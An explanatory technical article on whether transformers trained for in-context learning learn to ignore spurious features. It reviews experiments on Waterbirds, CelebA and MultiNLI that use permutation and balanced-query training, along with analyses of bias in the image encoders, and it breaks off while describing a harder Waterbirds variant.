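# Does training on spuriously correlated data teach in-context learners to ignore the spurious feature?

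## The question and the three explanations

In-context learning is a machine-learning model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model given *maison → house, chat → cat, chien →* will usually continue with *dog*. The solved examples are the context, and the unsolved item is the query. The ability drew wide attention with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Researchers now also study it by training small transformers (the type of neural network behind such models) from scratch on data they create.

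The alternative is in-weights learning, in which training stores the mapping from input to label in the weights and the model ignores the examples in its context. The two can produce the same outputs, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used two tests to tell them apart. Their training sequences contained eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a query character. To test for in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and randomly reassigned the labels for each sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the context. To test for in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the query character out of the labelled examples. Training on sequences that repeated a character, and on a large number of rare characters, made models more likely to use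 the context. In these experiments, models that got better at one kind of learning got worse at the other, but a single model could do both when some characters were far more frequent in training than others.

Both kinds of learning have trouble when a feature of the training data correlates with the label without determining it. Does an in-context learner trained on such data learn to ignore the feature and follow the examples in its context? If so, did the training cause this?

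### Core and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates spurious correlation with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a classifier can score well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature, which determines the label in both training and test data, and the landscape is the spurious feature. The paper calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to persist unchanged, which is a claim about future data as much as about the data in hand. A single set of photographs doesn't show that the landscape is the irrelevant feature.

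Two labels and two landscapes make four groups. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, whose experiments bear most directly on the question, number them g = 2y + s, where y is the label and s the spurious feature, each 0 or 1. For the animals this gives:

| | Pasture (s = 0) | Desert (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (y = 0) | group 0, majority | group 1, minority |
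| Camel (y = 1) | group 2, minority | group 3, majority |

Minority groups are small, so average accuracy barely reflects errors on them. The usual remedy is to compute accuracy in each group separately and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that an image network had 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so training accuracy did not reveal these failures.

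### Training a model to learn from examples

Controlled work on in-context learning largely follows a method from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each training sequence, they drew a new function, for instance a linear function f(x) = w·x with a random weight vector w in 20 dimensions. They then drew random inputs and wrote the sequence as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on. They trained a transformer to predict each value from everything before it, using gradient updates to reduce the squared error averaged over all positions.

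Since w keeps changing, storing any one w is of little use. The loss falls only if the transformer's weights come to hold a learning algorithm, a procedure that takes examples and returns a prediction for a new input. Researchers therefore treat the recipe as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The trained transformer came close to least squares, the optimal method for this problem, with a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain these results, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new function.

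For classification, class labels replace function values, and the loss becomes cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability the model gave the right label. Harutyunyan and colleagues feed their transformer image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, frozen image network computes from each photograph. If every sequence comes from one task, such as telling cows from camels, the mapping from image to label never changes and the model can memorise it. Experimenters can prevent this by training on many tasks, or by permutation, which shuffles the input dimensions differently for each sequence so that the mapping keeps changing.

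Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same distinction in Bayesian terms. A memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, and weights each one by how well it fits the context. A generalising predictor assumes only that the current task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. In three settings, including classification, their transformers behaved like one predictor or the other depending on the number of training tasks and the length of training. They model this behaviour as a tradeoff between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is.

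### What the training objective rewards

Suppose the animal photographs are blurry, and the shape that a model can make out agrees with the label 85% of the time. The landscape agrees with it 90% of the time. Cows and camels are equally common, and the two features err independently given the label. Out of 1,000 photographs, both features indicate the right animal in 765 and the wrong one in 15. In 135 only the landscape is right, and in 85 only the shape. When the features conflict, the odds in favour of the shape's answer are therefore

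$$\frac{0.85/0.15}{0.9/0.1} \approx 0.63,$$

which is a probability of 39%. The best predictor sides with the landscape. It is right 90% of the time overall, against 85% for a predictor that uses shape alone, and it is wrong on every single minority example. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, while the shape-only predictor gets 85% in all four groups.

The same arithmetic applies to in-context learning. Given a long context, a perfect in-context learner would estimate the two reliabilities at 85% and 90%, and it would correctly follow the landscape if the query came from the same source. A learner that is better at reading the examples therefore relies more firmly on the landscape.

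The landscape remains useful unless the model can read the core feature without error. If the shape's reliability rises to 95%, the odds in a conflict become 19/9, or 68%, so the predicted label now follows the shape. But the best probability still depends on the landscape, rising from 68% when the two features disagree to over 99% when they agree, and a model that tracks this difference has a lower cross-entropy loss.

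Suppose we now balance the queries, so that each animal appears equally often on each landscape, but leave the context as correlated as before. The landscape's factor in the odds becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the probability that the shape is right in a conflict returns to 85%, so a model that follows the landscape in a conflict is usually wrong. Training on correlated data rewards use of the feature unless the training objective breaks the correlation on the items that the model has to predict. Balanced-query training breaks it deliberately, but ordinary training preserves it by drawing context and query from the same correlated data.

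Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset with the same structure. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, while the digit matched it only 75% of the time. When the digit and the colour indicate different labels in the pooled sets, the digit is right about 35% of the time (odds of 3 to 5.67). A network trained to minimise average error reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% on test images where the colours were reversed. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the same test.

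### Two kinds of ignoring

Balanced queries remove the benefit of using the landscape, but they don't determine what a model learns instead. It may learn to ignore landscape whatever the context contains, or it may learn to infer from each context which feature to ignore. If landscape is the only spurious feature in training, both strategies can reach the same loss, and worst-group accuracy on cows and camels cannot distinguish them.

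They differ on new tasks. If the photographs are relabeled by landscape, so that the context pairs every pasture with one label and every desert with the other, a model that always ignores landscape will fail even though the examples are clear. Ignoring landscape also won't help if the spurious feature is a different one, such as time of day. Wurgaft and colleagues did not study spurious features, but their distinction carries over fairly naturally. A model trained with only one spurious feature can behave as if no other were possible, and always ignoring that feature is probably simpler to implement than working out which feature is spurious in each context.

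Identifying the spurious feature anew in each context also requires information that the context may not contain. In the blurry photographs, one feature predicts the label 90% of the time and the shape predicts it 85% of the time, so a learner with no other knowledge would have good reason to discard the shape. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that when all the data come from a single environment, distinguishing core from spurious features generally requires annotations of the spurious feature. A learner can receive these annotations alongside the examples. It might also learn, over many training tasks, some regularity in how spurious features look, but the skill would then work only where that regularity holds.

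### Three explanations of a robust learner

If a trained transformer does well on the minority groups, one explanation is learned disregard. The spurious feature was available, but training penalised its use, so the model's predictions stopped depending on it. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose the fixed form of this explanation for their single-task model, hypothesising that it learns to ignore the one spurious feature it trained with.

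The biased initialisation explanation is that the transformer's starting weights or the frozen embeddings already favoured the core feature before the training under study, so training had little to suppress. There is good evidence that such preferences exist. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on data in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily a linear classifier could read those features from the untrained networks.

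A feature's ease of reading can even outweigh its reliability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave networks a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable one with a much larger amplitude in the input. Because some reliance on a correlated feature can be optimal, they measured each network's reliance and subtracted that of the best possible classifier. When the less reliable feature was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude, the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier does. If the core feature were the easier one to read, the same effect would make a network look as if it had learned to resist the spurious one. Both studies concern in-weights learning, so applying them to in-context learners is an inference.

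The remaining explanation appeals to a circuit. An induction head, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it, is an attention head that completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. (Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input.) On a repeated random sequence the head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current item, and makes that continuation more likely. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, breaks the computation into four operations for a two-layer network that reads items and labels in turn. With the animals as items, they run as follows:

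1. In the first layer, each label attends to the photograph immediately before it, which it locates by position.
2. The layer writes the content of that photograph into the label's representation, in a separate subspace that leaves the label's own content intact. The position now holds "camel" together with a record of the camel photograph.
3. In the second layer, the query photograph is compared with these records, and attention goes to the label whose record matches.
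4. The layer copies that label to the query's position, where a classifier turns it into a prediction.

The match need not be exact. Olsson and colleagues also describe a "fuzzy" version that completes the pattern from similar items, and *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes that such a circuit can in principle solve some in-context tasks by finding the closest example and copying its value. This does not work for every task. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on linear functions, averaging the values of the nearest examples did far worse than the trained transformer.

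On this account, robustness comes with the circuit, because once the head forms, the model takes its answer from the most similar example in the context. This explains rather well why a model would follow its examples, but less well why it would ignore the landscape, since matching and copying favour neither feature. A cow in the desert gets the right label if its closest match is another cow, and the wrong one if it is another desert scene. Whether shape or landscape dominates the comparison depends on the embeddings, or on what training did to the matching step.

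### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can strengthen the spurious feature, replace it with a new one, or make it the target. The predictions below for learned disregard assume the fixed kind.

| Change | Learned disregard | Biased initialisation | Induction-head formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature, in training and at test | Balanced-query training still gives a robust model; ordinary training does not | Robustness disappears under both kinds of training | Robust only if the matching step learns to leave the feature out |
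| Stronger feature, at test only | Little change | Minority-group errors rise | Minority-group errors rise, because the closest match now shares the landscape |
| New spurious feature | The model uses it | The model uses it if it is easy to read | The model uses it if it weighs heavily in the comparison |
| Spurious feature becomes the target | Near chance, despite clear examples | Poor if the feature was faint from the start, good if it was strong | Follows the new labels as far as the comparison reflects the feature |

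A learner that identifies the spurious feature from context would differ from the fixed kind in the last two rows. It would resist the new feature, at least if that feature resembled the ones in training, and it would predict the old feature once the labels tracked it.

If a model fails to predict the spurious feature when that feature is the target, the failure is weak evidence on its own, because either learned disregard or a faint feature can cause it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation, can help by showing whether the information was present in the input and weakened as it passed through the network. Comparing balanced-query with ordinary training on the same embeddings also helps, because a preference that predates training should make both models robust. Tests with a stronger feature need care. If the experimenter strengthens the landscape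 by adding a signal absent from the original embeddings, the model may in effect be facing a new feature, and its failure would then also fit learned disregard.

The explanations can also be true together. Training might teach an induction head to compare photographs by shape alone, in which case the model would have learned to disregard the spurious feature, using a match-and-copy circuit to do so. The induction-head explanation further predicts that robustness should appear when the head forms and disappear when an experimenter disables it.

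## Training on a single task with a spurious feature

People usually design the algorithms that produce robust classifiers, such as ones that give minority groups extra weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn such an algorithm by training on sequences of labelled examples. In their simplest experiments, they use one classification task with one spurious feature, and vary whether they shuffle the embedding dimensions and whether the queries carry the same correlation as the context. Comparing the four combinations helps to separate a model's use of its context from its use of the spurious feature.

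### The data and the model

The main task is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, which let them set the correlation exactly. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

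DINOv2, a frozen image network trained without labels, computes the embeddings, which have 768 numbers each. The transformer follows the GPT-J design, has six layers and 80 million parameters, and is trained from scratch. Labels also enter the sequence as vectors, with a fixed random vector for one class and its negative for the other.

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on 2 million sequences with up to 512 context examples each. The two classes were equally common, and 10% of each class came from its minority group, so a full context held about 25 waterbirds on land and about as many landbirds on water. They evaluated each model on 8,192 sequences with contexts from the training set and queries from the test set, where all four groups were equally likely. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs. They chose the learning rate by test performance, which can inflate the reported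 accuracy, but choosing it on held-out validation images instead made no significant difference.

### The two failures of ordinary training

With $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label, $\tilde y_i$ for the vector that represents the label and $f_\theta$ for the transformer, ordinary training reduces the cross-entropy averaged over every image in the sequence:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\; f_\theta(x_1,\tilde y_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\tilde y_{i-1},x_i)\big).$$

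On Waterbirds, the resulting models had 87.0% worst-group accuracy with four context examples and 84.8% with 512, so more examples did not help. Four examples could hardly have taught the task, since copying the label of the most similar one gets 65.3%, so the models must have stored the task in their weights.

The models also used the background, which this loss rewards: their accuracy on the majority groups was considerably higher than on the worst group.

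This second failure is much more severe on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training with 512 examples gave 26.2% worst-group accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models were systematically wrong about at least one group. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) counts 1,387 blond men and 66,874 non-blond men in the training set, compared with 22,880 blond women and 71,629 non-blond women. Harutyunyan and colleagues composed their contexts of 25% non-blond men, 25% non-blond women, 5% blond men and 45% blond women. In such a context, 17% of the men and 64% of the women are blond, so gender helps predict hair colour but is most misleading for blond men.

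### Permutation

Harutyunyan and colleagues fixed the first failure by permuting the embedding dimensions. For each training sequence, they drew a random order of the 768 dimensions and applied it to every image in that sequence, including the queries.

Suppose, as a simplification, that one embedding dimension is high for waterbirds and low for landbirds. Without permutation, a model can learn to read it and ignore the labelled examples. Permutation might move it to position 12 in one sequence and position 640 in the next, so the model has to use the labelled examples to find it. Reordering every embedding in a sequence the same way preserves the distances between images, so the context still shows which images are alike.

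Harutyunyan and colleagues first tried rotating the embeddings, which mixes the dimensions as well as reordering them. Generating a new rotation for each sequence was too slow, and when they reused 10,000 stored rotations, the transformer could still memorise the data to some extent. Permutations take little compute, and 768 dimensions allow far more of them than any training run could use. They compare the technique to the random projections of inputs in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which found that the number of training tasks helped determine whether a transformer memorised or generalised.

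As expected, permutation made the Waterbirds models depend on their context examples, and they improved as they received more. Ordinary training with permutation gave 70.9% worst-group accuracy with four examples, well below the unpermuted models, and 92.6% with 512.

The permuted models could have memorised the original embedding space and learned to undo the shuffling. To test this, Harutyunyan and colleagues ran one model, trained with permutation and balanced queries, on sequences with randomly rotated embeddings. A model that relied on undoing a shuffle should do worse on these inputs, because almost no rotation merely reorders the dimensions. Accuracy did not change beyond statistical noise. The result also implies that if the model ignores the background, it cannot be doing so by ignoring a fixed set of dimensions.

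### Balanced queries

Permutation makes the context necessary but leaves the background as useful as before. Balanced-query training draws queries equally from all four groups to imitate test conditions, so the background is no longer useful.

Balancing only the last item in each sequence is not enough, because the ordinary loss also includes a prediction for every image in the context, and the background still predicts those labels well. When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained models this way on a version of Waterbirds with a strengthened background, the models did much better than ordinary ones at the full context length and about the same at shorter lengths. Computing the loss on the last item alone would avoid the problem, but training would be slow because each long sequence would yield only one prediction to learn from.

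Their solution was to insert a query after every labelled example. For three context examples, the sequence is

$$x_1,\ \tilde y_1,\ q_1,\ x_2,\ \tilde y_2,\ q_2,\ x_3,\ \tilde y_3,\ q_3,$$

where the $q$'s are these intermediate queries, which come from training images outside the context. The label of $q_1$ has to be predictable from one example, that of $q_2$ from two and that of $q_3$ from three, and the queries must not affect each other or the context. Two changes to the transformer achieve this:

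| Item | Position index | Items it can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | x₁ |
| ỹ₁ | 1 | x₁, ỹ₁ |
| q₁ | 2 | x₁, ỹ₁, q₁ |
| x₂ | 2 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂ |
| ỹ₂ | 3 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂, ỹ₂ |
| q₂ | 4 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂, ỹ₂, q₂ |
| x₃ | 4 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂, ỹ₂, x₃ |
| ỹ₃ | 5 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂, ỹ₂, x₃, ỹ₃ |
| q₃ | 6 | x₁, ỹ₁, x₂, ỹ₂, x₃, ỹ₃, q₃ |

The attention mask, which controls the items that each position can draw on, hides every query from all other items. If $M_{i,j}=1$ means that item $i$ can attend to item $j$, the rule is

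$$M_{i,j}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i<j,\\ 0 & \text{if } i>j \text{ and } j \text{ is a multiple of } 3,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The position indices skip the queries as well. Item $i$ gets the index $2\lfloor (i-1)/3\rfloor + (i-1) \bmod 3$, so $q_1$ and $x_2$ share index 2. Each query therefore occupies the place that the next image would have in a sequence without queries. A single pass through the transformer gives a prediction $\hat y_i$ for every context length, and the loss counts only the queries:

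$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}(y_{q_i},\hat y_i).$$

With 512 examples, the sequence grows from 1,025 items to 1,536, and all 512 predictions are on balanced data. This requires reusing minority photographs very often, because a quarter of the queries, 128 per sequence, show a waterbird on land, and Waterbirds has only 56 such photographs for context and queries together.

### The algorithms for comparison

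Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the transformers with three established methods. For each test sequence, they trained each method on the same context the transformers received, then used it to classify the same query.

1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) involves no training. It finds the context image whose embedding is closest to the query's and returns that image's label.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier, minimises the average loss over the training examples. When minority examples make up 10% of each class, each minority group is only 5% of the data, so a classifier can perform poorly on that group and still have a low average loss.

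GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the form used here, reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the classifier with gradients scaled by these weights. It needs to know the group of every training example, though not of the query.

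GroupDRO has a weakness that is also relevant to the transformers. Once a large network fits every training example, its loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst-group objective has little left to improve. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, GroupDRO under standard settings therefore did no better than ERM's 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore included a strong weight penalty among the settings they tried for GroupDRO. They also tuned the comparison methods separately for each context length but tuned each transformer only once, at the longest context, which if anything favours the comparison methods.

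The comparison favours the transformers in another respect. ERM and GroupDRO start afresh with at most 512 examples, while a transformer has already trained on millions of sequences from the same task. Even if it has memorised no images, it may have learned a procedure that suits this task.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Worst-group accuracy with 512 context examples, in per cent, was as follows. MultiNLI is a language task.

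| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8 | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| Ordinary training with permutation | 92.6 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| Balanced-query training | 86.9 | 27.5 | 86.9 |
| Balanced-query training with permutation | 92.0 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| 1-NN | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.5 |
| ERM | 88.5 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, permutation accounts for nearly all the improvement. The two permuted methods differ by 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of balanced-query training across runs (1.2). The difference is small mainly because DINOv2 embeddings represent the birds more clearly than the backgrounds. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of whether training can teach a model to ignore a spurious feature.

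1-NN does best on Waterbirds, although it has no mechanism for ignoring spurious features. The worst-group accuracy of balanced-query training with permutation also stays close to that of 1-NN as the context grows: 80.0% against 79.2% with 16 examples, 87.3% against 87.5% with 64, and 92.1% against 92.0% with 256. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that their models implement none of the three comparison algorithms. The Waterbirds results alone would not rule out an algorithm close to 1-NN, but on CelebA the same method scores 31 points higher than 1-NN.

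CelebA also separates the two ways of training. The table below gives worst-group accuracy at different context lengths:

| Context examples | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9 | 25.8 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with permutation | 20.7 | 12.4 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| Balanced-query | 25.8 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| Balanced-query with permutation | 26.9 | 27.0 | 47.3 | 60.5 | 68.5 |

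Ordinary training with permutation is the most direct test of whether correlated data by itself teaches an in-context learner to ignore the spurious feature. The model depends on its context, the context contains the correlation, and nothing in training marks gender as irrelevant. On CelebA, the model does not learn to ignore gender. Worst-group accuracy falls to 12.4% with 16 examples and recovers only to 26.0% with 512. The fall makes sense if the model is reading its context well, because it could infer that men aren't blond from a context of 16, which contains, on average, four non-blond men and fewer than one blond man.

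Changing only the queries raises worst-group accuracy at 512 examples from 26.0% to 68.5%. Both methods use the same frozen embeddings, the same permutation and the same mix of groups in the context, so a preference already in the embeddings cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the training objective can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature completely. The model still misclassifies almost a third of its worst group, and accuracy does not show how it arrives at its answers.

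Without permutation, however, balanced queries had almost no effect, raising accuracy on CelebA from 26.2% to 27.5%. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that affects GroupDRO. A transformer that ignores its context is an ordinary classifier, and balancing the queries gives minority examples more weight, which has little effect once the classifier fits all of them. On Waterbirds, training uses 2 million sequences with 128 queries each from a pool of 56 photographs, so the model classifies each waterbird on land more than four million times. Permutation gives the photograph a different embedding each time, so the model can't classify it from memory.

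Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained an image network, choosing the weight penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sampling all groups equally often then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. So balancing can work for in-weights learning too, provided something limits how closely the network fits its training data. Harutyunyan and colleagues used no weight penalty for their Waterbirds transformers, and permutation may have partly substituted for one.

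### A language task and a larger network

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers used the words *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in many of the contradictions, so these words are a spurious clue to the label. Harutyunyan and colleagues reduced the task to two classes, contradiction and non-contradiction.

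The MultiNLI results are much less informative than the CelebA results. Without permutation, balanced queries improved worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 86.9%, a clear gain given standard deviations of about 0.3 points. With permutation, the two methods nearly tied at 87.5% and 87.7%. ERM, which does nothing to resist the spurious feature, reached 87.6%, slightly above GroupDRO. Apparently, at least with 512 examples, little reliance on the negation words remained for any method to remove.

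Permutation was also less effective at making the models depend on their context. With only two examples, balanced-query training with permutation had 85.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 76.4% for ERM and 64.5% for 1-NN. Two examples can't contain that much information about contradiction, so the model must have stored much of the task in its weights despite the permutation. The reason is unclear. Permutation only reorders the numbers in each embedding, so a model could in principle classify by a property that doesn't depend on order, but no experiment has tested whether this happens on MultiNLI.

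Harutyunyan and colleagues also repeated the CelebA experiment with a larger transformer of 12 layers and 120 million parameters. Balanced-query training with permutation still did better than ordinary training with permutation, scoring 55.5% against 21.7%. But its standard deviation rose from 2.0 to 11.7 points, and its average fell below GroupDRO's 61.5%. The researchers suspect poor optimisation, since they had reduced the batch size from 24 to 8 sequences without retuning the learning rate or the length of training. The experiment supports the claim that balanced queries help, but not the idea that a larger model would be more robust.

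### Balancing the context instead

Anyone who can balance the queries can also balance the context, which removes the correlation from the examples. As a control, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds with contexts of 128 images, 32 from each group. Without permutation, worst-group accuracy was 86.1%, slightly higher than the 84.8% from ordinary training with 512 correlated examples. With permutation, it was 90.4%, slightly lower than the 92.0% from balanced-query training with 512 examples.

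These comparisons mix a change in balance with a change in context length. At 128 examples, balanced-query training with permutation scored 90.0% and ordinary training with permutation scored 89.9%, so the three permuted methods, which balance the context, the queries or neither, perform almost equally on this dataset at that length. Running the control on CelebA would be more informative, because the choice of queries made a large difference there.

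Balanced contexts also have a practical drawback. They train a model to work with balanced examples, which a user with a new task can supply only after finding out which group each example belongs to. Balanced-query training prepares a model for the correlated examples that people are more likely to have.

### The need for annotations

Balanced-query training requires annotations of the spurious feature. To draw queries equally from four groups, the experimenter must know the background of every bird or the gender of every face in the training set. The transformer doesn't need these annotations as input, because it can learn from the balanced queries which feature to discount.

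Even the ordinary models benefited somewhat from annotations, which were used to set the minority rate in the context at 10%, about twice the rate in Waterbirds as a whole. Without this adjustment, when the full training set replaced the 512 resampled examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.0% for 1-NN and from 88.5% to 84.2% for ERM, despite more than nine times as much data. GroupDRO, which does its own correction for group size, improved from 91.1% to 92.4% with the full set.

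After training, the model needs only images and class labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested a version that receives the group of every context example, which they encoded by adding a vector for the spurious feature to the one for the label. On CelebA, this raised the worst-group accuracy of balanced-query training with permutation from 27.0% to 39.2% with 16 context examples, but only from 68.5% to 69.6% with 512. The gain may be smaller because a long context contains enough blond men for the model to do without the group information. They found no improvement from this information on Waterbirds.

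The annotations were easy to get for all three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA comes with a gender attribute, and a word search finds the negations in MultiNLI. For other datasets, group labels can be prohibitively expensive and may miss the subtler biases that a model learns, according to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). Approximate annotations might be enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained GroupDRO on CelebA with lipstick in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, and still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy, against 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Balanced-query training might tolerate similar errors, but the GroupDRO network learns in its weights, and a transformer that learns from its context could respond differently to badly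 balanced queries.

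## Whether the image embeddings already favoured the right feature

A preference for birds over backgrounds could come from the frozen DINOv2 embeddings or from the transformer's random initial weights. A bias in the embeddings would help both ordinary and balanced-query models, which could hide a difference between them. Training could keep or overwrite a bias in the initial weights.

### What the embeddings make easy to read

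To measure the encoder's bias, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained linear probes on 512 examples to predict either the background or the kind of bird. They did the same for ResNet-50, an older image network trained on labelled photographs. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Encoder | Background | Kind of bird |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 65% | about 95% |
| ResNet-50 | about 81% | about 85% |

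The bird and the background are almost equally easy to read from ResNet-50 embeddings, but the bird is much easier to read from DINOv2 embeddings. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not state how they sampled the 512 examples. If bird and background were correlated in the sample as usual, the background probe might have learned to read the bird instead, which would make the background seem harder to read than it is.

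A low probe score also doesn't mean the information is missing. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied three encoders, including DINOv2, and report that a linear layer can predict both bird and background well. A linear classifier may need more than 512 examples to find the background. But 512 is also the longest context in these experiments, and permutation forces the transformer to find each feature again from the context, so a background that a linear classifier can't find in 512 examples is probably hard for the transformer to find too.

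The probe figures allow a rough estimate of how much ordinary training rewards using the background. The background matches the label in 90% of the context images. If a model reads it correctly 65% of the time, its reading matches the label in 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 62% of cases. When this reading conflicts with a 95% accurate reading of the bird, the odds in favour of the bird are

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.62/0.38} \approx 11.6,$$

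or 92%, assuming that the two readings err independently. Balancing the queries would raise this only to 95%. With the ResNet-50 figures, the bird would be right in 66% of conflicts under ordinary training and 85% under balanced queries. A real transformer uses graded evidence, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why the two training methods could tie on DINOv2 embeddings without either having taught the model to resist the background.

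Harutyunyan and colleagues also attribute 1-NN's strong performance on Waterbirds to DINOv2's bias. 1-NN does well only if images of the same kind of bird are usually closer together than images with the same background. Its 93.4% worst-group accuracy is therefore direct evidence that DINOv2 arranges the images this way.

### Other encoders

DINOv2's preference for the bird is not typical. Darbinyan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen Waterbirds embeddings, first on the usual correlated training set and then on equally large sets with as many water backgrounds as land ones. The balanced sets came from the test images, with separate images held out for testing. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

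| Encoder | Correlated training set | Balanced backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 22.7 |
| RegNetY | 83.5 | 94.1 | 10.6 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 94.6 | 6.1 |

The difference column roughly measures how much the correlation hurts performance, separately from how hard the birds are to recognise. This drop is almost four times as large with ResNet-50 as with DINOv2. RegNetY represents the birds about as well as DINOv2 when the backgrounds are balanced, but its performance drops more when they are not.

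Even DINOv2 has this problem to some extent. Darbinyan and colleagues used background annotations to train a linear autoencoder that splits each embedding into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part of the DINOv2 embeddings reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy, 5 points higher than one that used the whole embedding.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports Waterbirds accuracy by group for six encoders. The lowest group accuracy was 96.7% for DINOv2, 80.0% for its predecessor DINO and 50.7% for CLIP, which was trained to match images to text. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) also find that CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. If Harutyunyan and colleagues had used CLIP, the two training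 methods might well have differed in performance on ordinary Waterbirds.

DINOv2's preference probably comes more from its training than from its architecture. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares DINOv3, the next model in the series, with a copy that has random weights. The test images contained animals as small foreground objects. Linear regression on the trained model's embeddings explained 87% of the variation in the animals' positions, compared with only 17% for the untrained copy. This comparison is only suggestive for Waterbirds because it tested position rather than species.

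### Making the background easy to read

Because DINOv2 made Waterbirds a weak test, Harutyunyan and colleagues built a harder version, Waterbirds-severe. They scaled a constant vector $\tilde s$ to the average length of an image embedding, then added it to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracted it from those with the other. A linear probe could then identify the background with 100% accuracy. The embeddings still contained the same information about the birds.

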